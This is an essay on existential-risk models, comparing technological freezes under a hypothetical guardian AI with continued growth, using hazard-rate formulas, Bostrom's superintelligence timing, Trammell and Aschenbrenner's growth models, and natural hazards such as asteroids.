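| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | Close to 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | Close to 0% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 32% |

If the hazard rate is constant and above zero, the chance of survival eventually falls below any given level, and a lower rate only postpones this. To have some chance of surviving forever, humanity needs the rate to keep falling fast enough that the total hazard over all time is finite. If the rate starts at 1 in 1,000 per year and halves every century, the total approaches about 0.144, and humanity has about an 87 percent chance of surviving forever. If the rate instead falls as 1/(1,000 + *t*), with *t* in years, the chance of survival is 50 percent after 1,000 years and 10 percent after 9,000, and it continues to fall toward zero.

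### Why permanent stagnation rules out permanent survival

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this formula to technology. In its simplest model, the human-made hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The hazard may rise when people learn to engineer viruses and fall when they learn to make vaccines quickly, but it never quite reaches zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant, so the chance of surviving forever is zero, even if further progress would have made people safe.

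In one thought experiment, a disaster returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialization and biological dangers again. If the century were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

This picture fits a freeze that keeps breaking down better than one maintained by a competent guardian, which would try to prevent the standoffs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also leave natural hazards out of their calculation, so their result would not apply to a guardian that removed every human-made danger. The survival formula would still apply, because the total hazard is *n* + *m* + *g*, for natural catastrophes, human-made ones and those the guardian causes. Even if a full freeze brings *m* to zero, the chance of survival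 still goes to zero over time if *n* + *g* stays above some fixed positive level.

Guardian-only research can avoid this result if the guardian keeps finding better defences and making itself more reliable. A temporary freeze also avoids it, because the total hazard over a limited number of years is finite. The result is therefore mainly an argument against a permanent full freeze.

In the same model, moving quickly can reduce risk, because the risk at each level of technology is roughly the yearly hazard rate multiplied by the years people spend there. A dangerous stage with a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000 carries about a 10 percent risk if it lasts a century and about 5 percent if it lasts fifty years. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* makes this case for general readers, arguing that stagnation is the risky choice and that growth leads to safety.

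This reasoning depends on dangerous and protective developments speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve with time, whatever happens to technology. If technology then speeds up, its dangers can grow faster than the safety measures improve, and the chance of permanent survival can drop to zero. A complete halt to technology would therefore do well in that example, because the safety measures would keep improving. A defender of a full freeze could hope for something similar from better treaties, schools and government, but these would not remove natural hazards such as asteroids.

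### When progress becomes safer than a freeze

A civilization's chance of survival can be high over the next hundred or thousand years even if it approaches zero in the long run. At a constant annual risk of 1 in 870,000, the average time until catastrophe is 870,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a civilization whose technology is frozen at a safe enough level could last an arbitrarily long time on average. If progress led to a higher risk that never fell, the frozen civilization would last longer on average, although both would eventually die out.

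A simple example shows how the answer changes with the horizon. Suppose that advancing carries a one-off risk *q*, after which the hazard rate is *h*′, while freezing carries a constant rate *h*. The chance of being alive after *t* years is (1 − *q*) × e^(−*h*′*t*) with progress and e^(−*ht*) with a freeze. The two are equal when

*t* = −ln(1 − *q*) / (*h* − *h*′)

Until that time, people are more likely to be alive if they froze technology than if they advanced it, and afterwards the reverse is true. The next table uses illustrative inputs, with *h*′ = 0 on the assumption that progress eventually removes all danger.

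| Hazard rate during the freeze | Break-even if *q* = 1% | If *q* = 10% | If *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 10 years | 105 years | 693 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 101 years | 1,054 years | 6,931 years |
| 1 in 870,000 per year | 8,744 years | 91,700 years | 603,000 years |

The yearly risk during the freeze matters more here than the time horizon. If the guardian reduces the danger to natural extinction alone, the accumulated risk of the freeze takes longer than all of recorded history to match a 10 percent gamble on progress. If the guardian has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing fatally, the accumulated risk reaches 10 percent in about a century. A full freeze is therefore attractive only if the guardian is extremely reliable.

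For someone who wants as many years of civilization as possible before a given date, that date must be further away than the table suggests for progress to be the better choice. The risk from progress comes at the start, so a catastrophe then would lose nearly all of those years. With *q* at 10 percent and *h* at 1 in 1,000, progress gives the higher expected number of years only if the date is more than about 215 years away, roughly twice the break-even time.

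The assumption that progress removes all danger also favors progress. If *h*′ were half of *h*, the break-even times would double, and if *h*′ were no lower than *h*, progress would never break even. Nobody knows whether *h*′ would be low, because it depends on technologies that do not exist yet.

### If only new inventions are dangerous

The calculation gives a very different result if standing still is safe. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2010) describes a "Russian roulette" theory of economic growth, in which nearly all new ideas make people better off but each has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. Each invention adds to the total risk, as each exposure does in the ruin argument of Taleb and colleagues.

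Total risk depends on the number of inventions, however many years they take. A society that stops inventing takes no further risk, so a permanent full freeze is the safest choice. Slowing down doesn't reduce the total, because people still make the same inventions later. A temporary freeze doesn't either, unless people use the time to make the next inventions safer. Allowing some inventions and forbidding others helps only if the guardian can recognize the dangerous ones in advance.

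Whether people would want to stop depends partly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Jones points out that sushi for breakfast adds little for someone who already has it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, whereas another year of life is still valuable. In his simple model, if the benefit falls quickly enough, a rich society eventually gives up growth for safety and can then last forever. If it falls more slowly, the society keeps growing until a catastrophe ends it. In his more complex model, researchers can also work on life-saving ideas, and safety may slow growth, for example from 4 percent to 1 percent a year, but never stops it completely.

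The roulette model leaves out the risk from technology that already exists, which is the danger in the opening example of Jones's own paper. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance, and perhaps a one-in-two chance, of ending in nuclear war. Nuclear weapons were already seventeen years old, so a freeze on new technology that began in 1961 would have left both the weapons and the quarrel in place.

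Jones later applied similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma*. In his model, as summarized by Houlden (2024), people switch on an AI that brings unusually fast growth and a yearly risk of extinction, then choose how long to run it. The answer depends heavily on how much they value becoming richer. Under one common assumption, in which doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, Jones finds that large gains can justify even a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, though they don't reduce that chance.

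### When slowing down is safer than stopping

A guardian could also slow invention without stopping it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this option by letting transition risk depend on the speed of development. Suppose the risk per year is proportional to *v*^*z*, where *v* is the speed and *z* measures how strongly the risk depends on it. Covering a given stretch of technology takes a time proportional to 1/*v*, so the total risk from the stretch is proportional to *v*^(*z* − 1).

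If *z* is 1, speed doesn't change the total transition risk, as in roulette. If *z* is below 1, going faster lowers the total. If *z* is above 1, transition risk is convex, meaning that running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. This could happen if inspectors can watch only one laboratory properly at a time. If *z* is 2, halving the speed halves the total.

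Convex transition risk gives a guardian a reason to slow research, but state risk keeps accumulating in the meantime. Suppose a stretch of technology would take a century at the present speed, with a state hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, a transition risk of 4 percent at that speed, and *z* equal to 2. These figures are invented, and the totals are approximate.

| Speed | Time taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
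|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 50 years | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Present | 100 years | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Half | 200 years | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| One quarter | 400 years | 4% | 1% | 5% |

Half speed is safest in this example, and going much slower is as bad as not slowing down at all. A guardian practising selective permission could set such a pace by limiting how many risky experiments run at once. If there were no state risk, however, all the danger would come from development, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the safest speed would then be zero.

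Running experiments faster may be less dangerous than it looks, because some protections cover many laboratories at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, protects people from ten laboratories about as well as from one, so it is more worthwhile when many experiments run at the same time. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own. The case for spreading experiments out over time therefore weakens as a society relies more on shared protection.

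### How long to wait before taking a risk

A 2021 model by Binder gives a rule for when a temporary freeze should end. The model weighs the background danger of waiting against the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence. The rule, as summarized in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is to wait until the proportional gain in safety from further delay equals the background hazard rate.

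The rule follows from the survival formula. If people launch after *t* years, they must first survive the wait and then survive the launch, so the chance of success is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *q*(*t*))

where *q*(*t*) is the risk at launch. Suppose that launching now has a 90 percent chance of going well and launching next year would have a 90.9 percent chance. Waiting raises the chance by one part in a hundred, so it is worthwhile unless the background hazard is above about 1 percent per year. As safety work runs into diminishing returns, the yearly gain shrinks until it no longer covers the hazard.

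The following table applies the rule to a launch that would carry a 10 percent risk today. The model assumes that a successful launch ends all danger, and the inputs are again illustrative.

| Background hazard rate | Best wait if launch risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if it falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 22 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 44 years | 231 years |
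| 1 in 870,000 per year | 87 years | 674 years |

The 200-year wait under Goertzel's AI Nanny is within this range, but it would make sense only if safety progress were slow and the background hazard fairly low. None of the waits is permanent, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone, and any chance of lasting safety is better than that. If the freeze also stops safety research, the launch risk does not fall, and the best wait is zero.

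### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's own 2026 calculation gives much shorter waits, because its background hazard is the chance that a living person dies of anything, including old age. He puts this at 1 in 40 per year, 250 times the middle rate in the table. If the launch risk is 10 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once under his formula and to wait for decades under Binder's rule.

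Bostrom compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill her immediately, but without it she will probably die soon anyway. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they might live for another 1,400. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

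(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable. This startling figure depends on very successful medicine. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

When people can choose to wait, how fast the launch risk is falling matters more than how much risk is acceptable. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 percent instead, the best wait is about eight months. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing briefly before its full release, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have the real system to test. This would give a guardian a reason to place a temporary freeze late, just before a dangerous technology comes into use, and to let safety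 researchers keep working on the technology during the freeze.

These results count only the interests of people alive today, whereas Bostrom's 2003 argument for accepting very long delays counted everyone who might ever live. The two papers answer different questions, so they do not contradict each other. In the discussion under the forum version, Bostrom wrote that he studied the narrower view as one part of a more complicated ethics and would not endorse it as a complete one. One reader objected that earlier generations, following the same reasoning, would have risked everything on very slim chances of immortality and might have driven humanity extinct.

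The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more angrily in *Full speed ahead!*, calling the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere outcome of a calculation. He also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want. Many people care what happens to humanity after their own deaths, and Häggström thinks most would find it absurd to accept a 95 percent chance of extinction for the sake of living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

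The objection about preferences is strong, because even moderate concern for future generations could greatly lower the acceptable risk. It is less clear how much concern people have. Another reader in the forum discussion pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom responds to the objection about consent by saying that a patient also benefits from knowing the odds, whoever makes the final decision. But Häggström's demand for consent would also apply to a guardian AI, because a permanent freeze would deny people alive today any treatment that needs new technology, and many of them might not agree to that.

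A guardian could make waiting more acceptable by improving medicine first. Bostrom estimates that if people expected ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years, a further 50 years of safety work would be no worse for them than a wait of less than ten years is now. Goertzel's nanny, which is instructed to help abolish disease and involuntary death, could therefore justify a longer freeze than a guardian that stopped medical research.

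Longer lives would not ensure that the freeze ever ended. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding it should. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference would have taken over. He thinks that competition among many rivals would probably prevent this, but that the danger is greater when a single actor controls the timing, as a guardian would.

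## Whether further technology would bring the danger down

A permanent freeze on technology gives up lasting safety only if further technology would have brought it. If more advanced civilizations would always be at least as dangerous as the present one, the freeze sacrifices no safety. Anyone who objects to stagnation on these grounds therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to fall.

### The time of perils

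The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined species on many planets discovering science and soon making inventions that could save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some species set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) uses Sagan's phrase for the hypothesis that humanity faces several centuries of high existential risk, followed by low risk if it survives them. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous. Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, thinks people could later make the risk very small.

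In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill applies this idea to stagnation. People might stop advancing at an unsustainable level, where they can make terrible weapons but have no good defences against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff with no rope, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in "Securing Posterity", an article in *Works in Progress*. Both arguments assume that further progress would eventually bring humanity to a safer level of technology.

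How much a freeze would cost depends on how soon the danger would otherwise have fallen, and how far. Let *r* be the risk per century during the time of perils, *N* the number of perilous centuries and *s* the risk per century afterwards. In Thorstad's model, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] × (1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × (1 − *s*)/*s*

With *r* at 20 percent, this gives the following results.

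| Length of the perilous period | If later risk is 10% per century | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 7 centuries | 65 | 641 |
| 5 centuries | 6 | 35 | 330 |
| 10 centuries | 5 | 14 | 111 |

If the risk stays at 20 percent forever, humanity can expect four more centuries. A later drop to 10 percent adds very little to that, so a full freeze that prevented such a drop would barely reduce safety. The freeze is a disaster only if the danger would otherwise have fallen far and fairly soon. Thorstad thinks such a fall is unlikely.

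### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has raised the risk of catastrophe so far, advice to speed it up rests on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their policy model is an attempt to replace that hope with a reason. In the model, the hazard rate from human activity is

*h* = *c* × *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they ignored safety, and *x* is the share of that amount they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The constant *c* sets the overall scale.

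Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *a* is above zero, so new technology always makes the world more dangerous if people don't change their behaviour. They also assume that *b* is larger than *a*. With the values in their simulation, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep their old standard of living, *x* falls to one half and the hazard halves. They could also consume about 41 percent more than before without changing the hazard.

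Whether people choose the safer option depends on how much they still want to consume. In this model, as in Jones's, a rich person gains little from another 1 percent of consumption but has a better life to lose. A planner gives up consumption until the benefit of the last 1 percent equals the harm from raising the hazard by 1 percent, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy.

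The benefit of another 1 percent of consumption is proportional to *C*^(1 − *γ*), where *C* is consumption and *γ* measures how quickly people tire of having more. If *γ* is 1.5, this benefit halves each time consumption quadruples. The value of the future eventually levels off, so the planner has to also halve the hazard to keep the two sides equal. Humanity then has some chance of surviving forever. If *γ* is 1, the hazard still falls, but too slowly to prevent eventual extinction. If *γ* is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant rate above zero.

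The result is a Kuznets curve, a pattern economists already knew from pollution. Societies accept new dangers while they are poor and want the goods, then pay to remove them as they grow rich. The simulation starts in 1949 with the possibility of a nuclear war between superpowers. In it, the hazard reaches about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks around 2050 and then declines, which leaves humanity with about a 65 percent chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe from now on.

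That figure depends on very large sacrifices. With the simulation's numbers, the share of potential output that people consume eventually halves about every 58 years, although they still get richer because output grows faster than the share shrinks. Actual spending on safety is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent roughly $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of world output. They think this greatly underestimates what people sacrifice, because regulation also has costs and many safety measures serve other purposes too. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that the actual policy response is far from optimal.

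In the simulation, a short speedup or pause in technology has a modest effect. A ten-year leap forward today would raise the chance of permanent survival by 0.7 percentage points, and a temporary ten-year freeze would lower it by about the same amount. A 200-year freeze, as long as Goertzel's, would cut the chance from 65 percent to about 53 percent if the guardian did nothing else to reduce the danger.

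In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner go further and claim that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, people don't have to choose between consuming more and being safer. A positive rate could still be slow, but in the 2024 model, with the simulation's numbers, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for permanent survival to be possible. If a guardian practising selective permission let technology improve by only a fixed amount each year, a human-made catastrophe would eventually come.

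In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly deny that they are arguing against regulating risky technology, since earlier and stricter regulation is one of the main ways that growth lowers risk in their model. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, overstates the argument when it takes the new version to mean that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure" to danger.

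### When danger outruns safety

The previous section mentioned a case in which faster progress is fatal because safety measures improve at their own pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct it by making the hazard equal to technology multiplied by a safety factor. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, where *t* is time and a higher *k* means faster growth. The safety factor falls as 1/(1 + *t*)^2, however fast or slow technology is. The hazard rate is therefore

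*h*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2)

The total hazard over all time is 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1, and infinite if *k* is 1 or more. The table gives some example values.

| *k* | Total hazard | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen technology) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 0% |

A full freeze is the safest choice here. The last row also shows that a falling hazard rate doesn't make a path safe, because with *k* at 1.5 the rate falls every year and a catastrophe is still certain. A guardian that lifted its bans whenever the yearly danger had fallen would approve that path at every review.

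Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that people do not improve safety on a fixed timetable, but spend more on it when they are richer or in greater danger. This is a fair point about spending, but some kinds of safety seem to need time more than money. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis using ordinary teleprinters, because the crisis had badly frightened both sides. A full freeze gives people time to catch up if most future safety comes from experience of this sort, but it prevents most of those gains if they depend on better vaccines, sensors and shelters.

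Extra time is also useful only if someone uses it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development plan. The knowledge from the early research continues to protect the more capable systems that come later. In a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, this policy lowers the risk to 8 percent, even when safety research is only just productive enough for the laboratory to meet both its safety limit and its deadline. The scenario uses one forecasting group's judgements, and as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model supports a temporary freeze in which safety research continues.

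The reply about spending also assumes that somebody chooses well. One reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, worried that competing states might behave differently from a single sensible planner. A country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures could overturn their result if the failures were severe and lasted long enough.

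A guardian AI could remove that failure, because it would be a single planner. The planner in the model behaves much like a guardian practising selective permission, in that it lets technology grow and decides how much of it people may use. But the planner also understands the danger. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility of a very powerful AI whose values become fixed before anybody realizes that consumption raises the risk of extinction. Such an AI might underestimate the risk and never take the precautions that a rich society takes in the model.

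### How strong is the case for a safer future?

Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this was true of earlier writers. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's 2019 model the best argument for the hypothesis. He rejects the model because it makes danger depend on how much people consume, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology itself. For example, consuming less would not make a society much safer from a weapon that anyone could build.

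In the discussion under the 2019 draft, one commenter defended the original assumption by arguing that understanding synthetic biology is harmless and that the danger comes from having many laboratories that make exotic organisms. He conceded that AI might be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether there are a hundred copies or one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives Thorstad's criticism. They have a point, because the hazard in it rises directly with the level of technology. But the model reaches a safe future only because *b* is larger than *a*, which means people can always give up enough consumption to outweigh the added danger. This is an assumption about technologies nobody has invented yet. If somebody discovered one of Nielsen's cheap and simple recipes for ruin, billions spent on air filters might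 make no difference, and *b* could then be smaller than *a*. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they regard as another way for civilization to end.

Risk would also have to stay low. Thorstad asks whether we can expect institutions founded today, or their descendants, to still be limiting risk millions of years from now. He is questioning the hope of lowering risk in all future centuries at once, but the question also applies to the second half of the time of perils hypothesis. A civilization would have to keep risk at 0.1 percent per century, which is very low by present standards, through every war, revolution and change of government.

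None of this shows that the danger will stay high, but it means the stagnation objection depends on the mere possibility that further technology would reduce it. That possibility may be enough for someone who cares about the very long run. If there is even a one in ten chance that risk will fall from 20 percent to 0.1 percent per century after five centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20 percent, the expected future is about 37 centuries, compared with four if technology is frozen at the 20 percent level. Nearly all of the difference comes from the case in which risk falls. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries gains much less from allowing further technology, and may reasonably prefer a guardian that makes those centuries safer.

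### If progress also brings the end nearer

Ord, who accepts the time of perils view, found a gap in the usual case for speeding up progress. His Forethought paper *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a burst of progress that puts all of civilization one year ahead of where it would have been. The effect depends on what eventually ends civilization.

Suppose a civilization has five years left, and life in those years is worth 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 60. Now suppose progress jumps ahead by a year. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, people live through years worth 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the total rises to 65. If an invention will end everything, they also reach that invention a year sooner, so they get only the years worth 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the total falls to 50. They have only skipped the first year, which Ord compares to skipping an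 early track on an album that keeps getting better.

The proof holds however quality changes over time, as long as the skipped year was worth living and progress brings the end forward by as much as it does everything else. Endings that progress could bring forward in this way include nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy. The timing of other endings, such as supervolcanic eruptions and the death of the sun, doesn't depend on progress. Ord does not try to say which kind is more likely.

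The apparent conflict with Trammell and Aschenbrenner arises because they are describing a different danger. In their main model, a civilization that speeds up its progress by a year spends one less year in nuclear standoffs, so it is more likely to survive. In Ord's second case, the danger comes from a particular invention, and inventing it sooner doesn't avoid the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result for some kinds of transition risk, where speed has no effect on the total danger.

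Ord's argument is about the speed of progress, and he says it does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis, so it doesn't support a permanent full freeze. It gives more support to a temporary freeze, because delaying progress is the reverse of advancing it. If humanity's end will come from an invention, a 200-year freeze adds 200 years of life at the present standard before people reach it. If the end has a fixed date, the freeze adds those 200 years but removes 200 years at the highest standard people would have reached. In both cases, people also have to survive the freeze.

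Some supporters of progress might reply that it protects people from natural disasters and so lengthens the future. Ord finds this idea intriguing but hard to make work, because there is little natural extinction risk to remove and progress seems to be introducing larger dangers. He is more favorable to advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. But he points out that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, the other parts must be worse than average. That could be an argument for delaying much of science and technology while moral and institutional progress continues. A guardian could do this by granting permission selectively.

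### When the guardian supplies the safety

All these arguments are about a world without a guardian AI. Growth is supposed to help because it eventually leads people to control their technology. A guardian would control it from the start, so it would serve as the rope that the climber in MacAskill's comparison lacks.

Stopping new inventions would not be enough. In the discussion under the 2019 draft, one reader used Ord's estimates to suggest that if growth stopped now, human-made risk over the next century would drop from about 19 percent to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Another participant replied that most of the 19 percent comes from technologies expected later in the century. He took 1 percent per century as an example of the present rate and guessed that most of it came from existing sources such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, so halting growth might lower the rate only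 to 0.8 percent.

Both can be right, since one compares a freeze with future dangers and the other compares it with the present danger. At 0.8 percent per century, a frozen world would take about 2,800 years to accumulate a 20 percent risk. A guardian could lower the risk much further by also dismantling existing weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula gives a rough idea of how much a guardian's restraint could reduce the danger. They note that richer societies and more patient ones choose similar policies, and a guardian can be patient without being rich. Suppose a guardian takes over around 2050, when the hazard in their simulation peaks at nearly 0.2 percent a year, and values humanity's survival a hundred times as much as the ordinary planner does. It would let people consume about 16 percent of what they could, and the hazard would fall to a fortieth, or about 1 in 22,000 per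 year. If the guardian then froze technology, the chance of survival would stay above 65 percent for nearly ten thousand years.

The guardian therefore weakens the argument for growth, because people no longer have to become rich before somebody takes their safety seriously. But under the same formula, the guardian's civilization is still better off growing. If technology kept advancing under those restrictions, the hazard would continue to fall, because each advance would let the guardian provide the same standard of living with less danger. The chance of avoiding a human-made catastrophe forever would then be about 99 percent. People would also get steadily richer, whereas the freeze would have kept them at 16 percent of what they could consume.

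That comparison favors growth too much because it leaves out transition risk. It also depends on *b* being larger than *a*. Someone who expects a recipe for ruin has good reason to reject both simplifications and to prefer a guardian that stops the search for new inventions. Letting only the guardian do research is a possible compromise in this case, since under a full freeze the guardian has to rely on restraint alone.

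Restraint may also depend on people's consent. Goertzel's AI nanny has orders to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, and a population held to 16 percent of its possible consumption might well object. People who already live comfortably would have less reason to vote against the restrictions. Selective permission could make people comfortable, whereas a full freeze in a poor world would require the most patience from the poorest people.

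Thorstad's question about lasting institutions also applies to the guardian. If switching on the guardian ends the time of perils, that time stays over only while the guardian works. If the guardian reduced human-made risk to almost nothing, most of the remaining danger would come from natural hazards and the guardian's own failure.

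## Natural hazards that present technology cannot stop

A guardian AI that removed every human-made danger and never broke down would still leave people exposed to asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. How much that matters depends on how often such natural disasters would kill everyone, and the best evidence about that is how long humans have already survived.

### What two million years of survival implies

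There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and any list of natural hazards may be incomplete. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by testing which extinction rates are hard to reconcile with human survival so far. It uses the survival formula with a constant hazard rate. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. At an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, it would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so higher rates are unlikely. A stricter test rejects a rate only if it would have made the chance of survival one in a million.

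| Record of survival | Rate is probably below | Rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure of 1 in 870,000 is the most optimistic of these limits because it counts the whole genus as a survivor, although *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out. A pessimist could count only our own species, which gives a limit of 1 in 87,000. The choice matters a great deal over a very long freeze, since the chance of surviving a million years is about 32 percent at the first rate but only about 1 in 100,000 at the second.

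The true rate could be much lower than any of these limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list how often the largest known catastrophes happen. If every asteroid at least 5 kilometres wide, every flood of lava on the scale linked to mass extinctions, every dangerously close supernova and every gamma-ray burst aimed at Earth killed everyone, the extinction rate from these hazards would be about 1 in 4.7 million per year. The chance of surviving a million years would be 81 percent. Diseases, slow changes in climate and unknown hazards could account for some of the gap between this estimate and the upper limit.

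The method may suffer from survivorship bias. Only a species that survived can study its own past, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this on the 200,000-year record by supposing that humans had to reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before they could study their past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so quickly, and their pasts would be short. A long past is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. In their simplest model, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly the stage usually arrives.

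The argument fails if the stage needs a fixed time that no species can shorten. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, every species that asked the question would have survived at least that long, even if the odds had been against it. The paper describes this as implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. It adds that the record of asteroids, eruptions and mass extinctions from many millions of years ago is much less affected by this bias and also fits a low extinction rate.

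### The main hazards

The frequencies in this table, apart from those for comets and the Sun, come from the same paper. The two figures for super-eruptions are competing estimates.

| Hazard | How often | What people can do now | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | Every 500,000 years | Find most of them years ahead | A proven way to move one |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | Every 6 million years | Find nearly all of them | A far stronger push |
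| Large long-period comet | Probably rarer than asteroids; uncertain | Spot it months or a few years ahead | Earlier warning and a spacecraft ready to launch |
| Super-eruption (over 1,000 cubic km) | Every 17,000 or every 1.1 million years | Monitor volcanoes and store food | A way to cool or release the magma |
| Flood of lava linked to mass extinction | Every 20 to 32 million years | Very little | Almost everything |
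| Nearby supernova | Every 100 million years | Watch nearby stars | Protection for crops and the ozone layer |
| Gamma-ray burst | Every 170 million years | Nothing beforehand | Any warning, and the same protection |
| Brighter Sun | Once, in about a billion years | Nothing yet | A way to shade or move Earth, or leave it |

### Asteroids

Of these hazards, people have come closest to a defence against asteroids. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. According to NASA, the impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit by 33 minutes, and the rock it threw into space roughly doubled the spacecraft's push. The pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun also became 0.15 seconds shorter. *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* (2026) reports a change of 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second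 in the pair's speed.

DART's push would have been much too small to save anyone at short notice. Earth takes about three and a half minutes to travel the length of its own radius. If Didymos had been heading for the centre of Earth, and the push made it arrive 0.15 seconds earlier on each orbit, turning the hit into a miss would have taken about 1,400 orbits, or roughly 3,000 years. With 30 years' warning, people would need about a hundred times the push. An asteroid 5 kilometres wide would also be around 300 times heavier, so deflecting it in that time would take about 30,000 spacecraft like DART.

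Nuclear explosives carry far more energy per kilogram than other options, so engineers would probably use them against an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction, though nobody has tested this in space. A guardian AI that dismantled every nuclear weapon to prevent war would also remove the most promising defence against such asteroids, unless it kept some explosives for itself.

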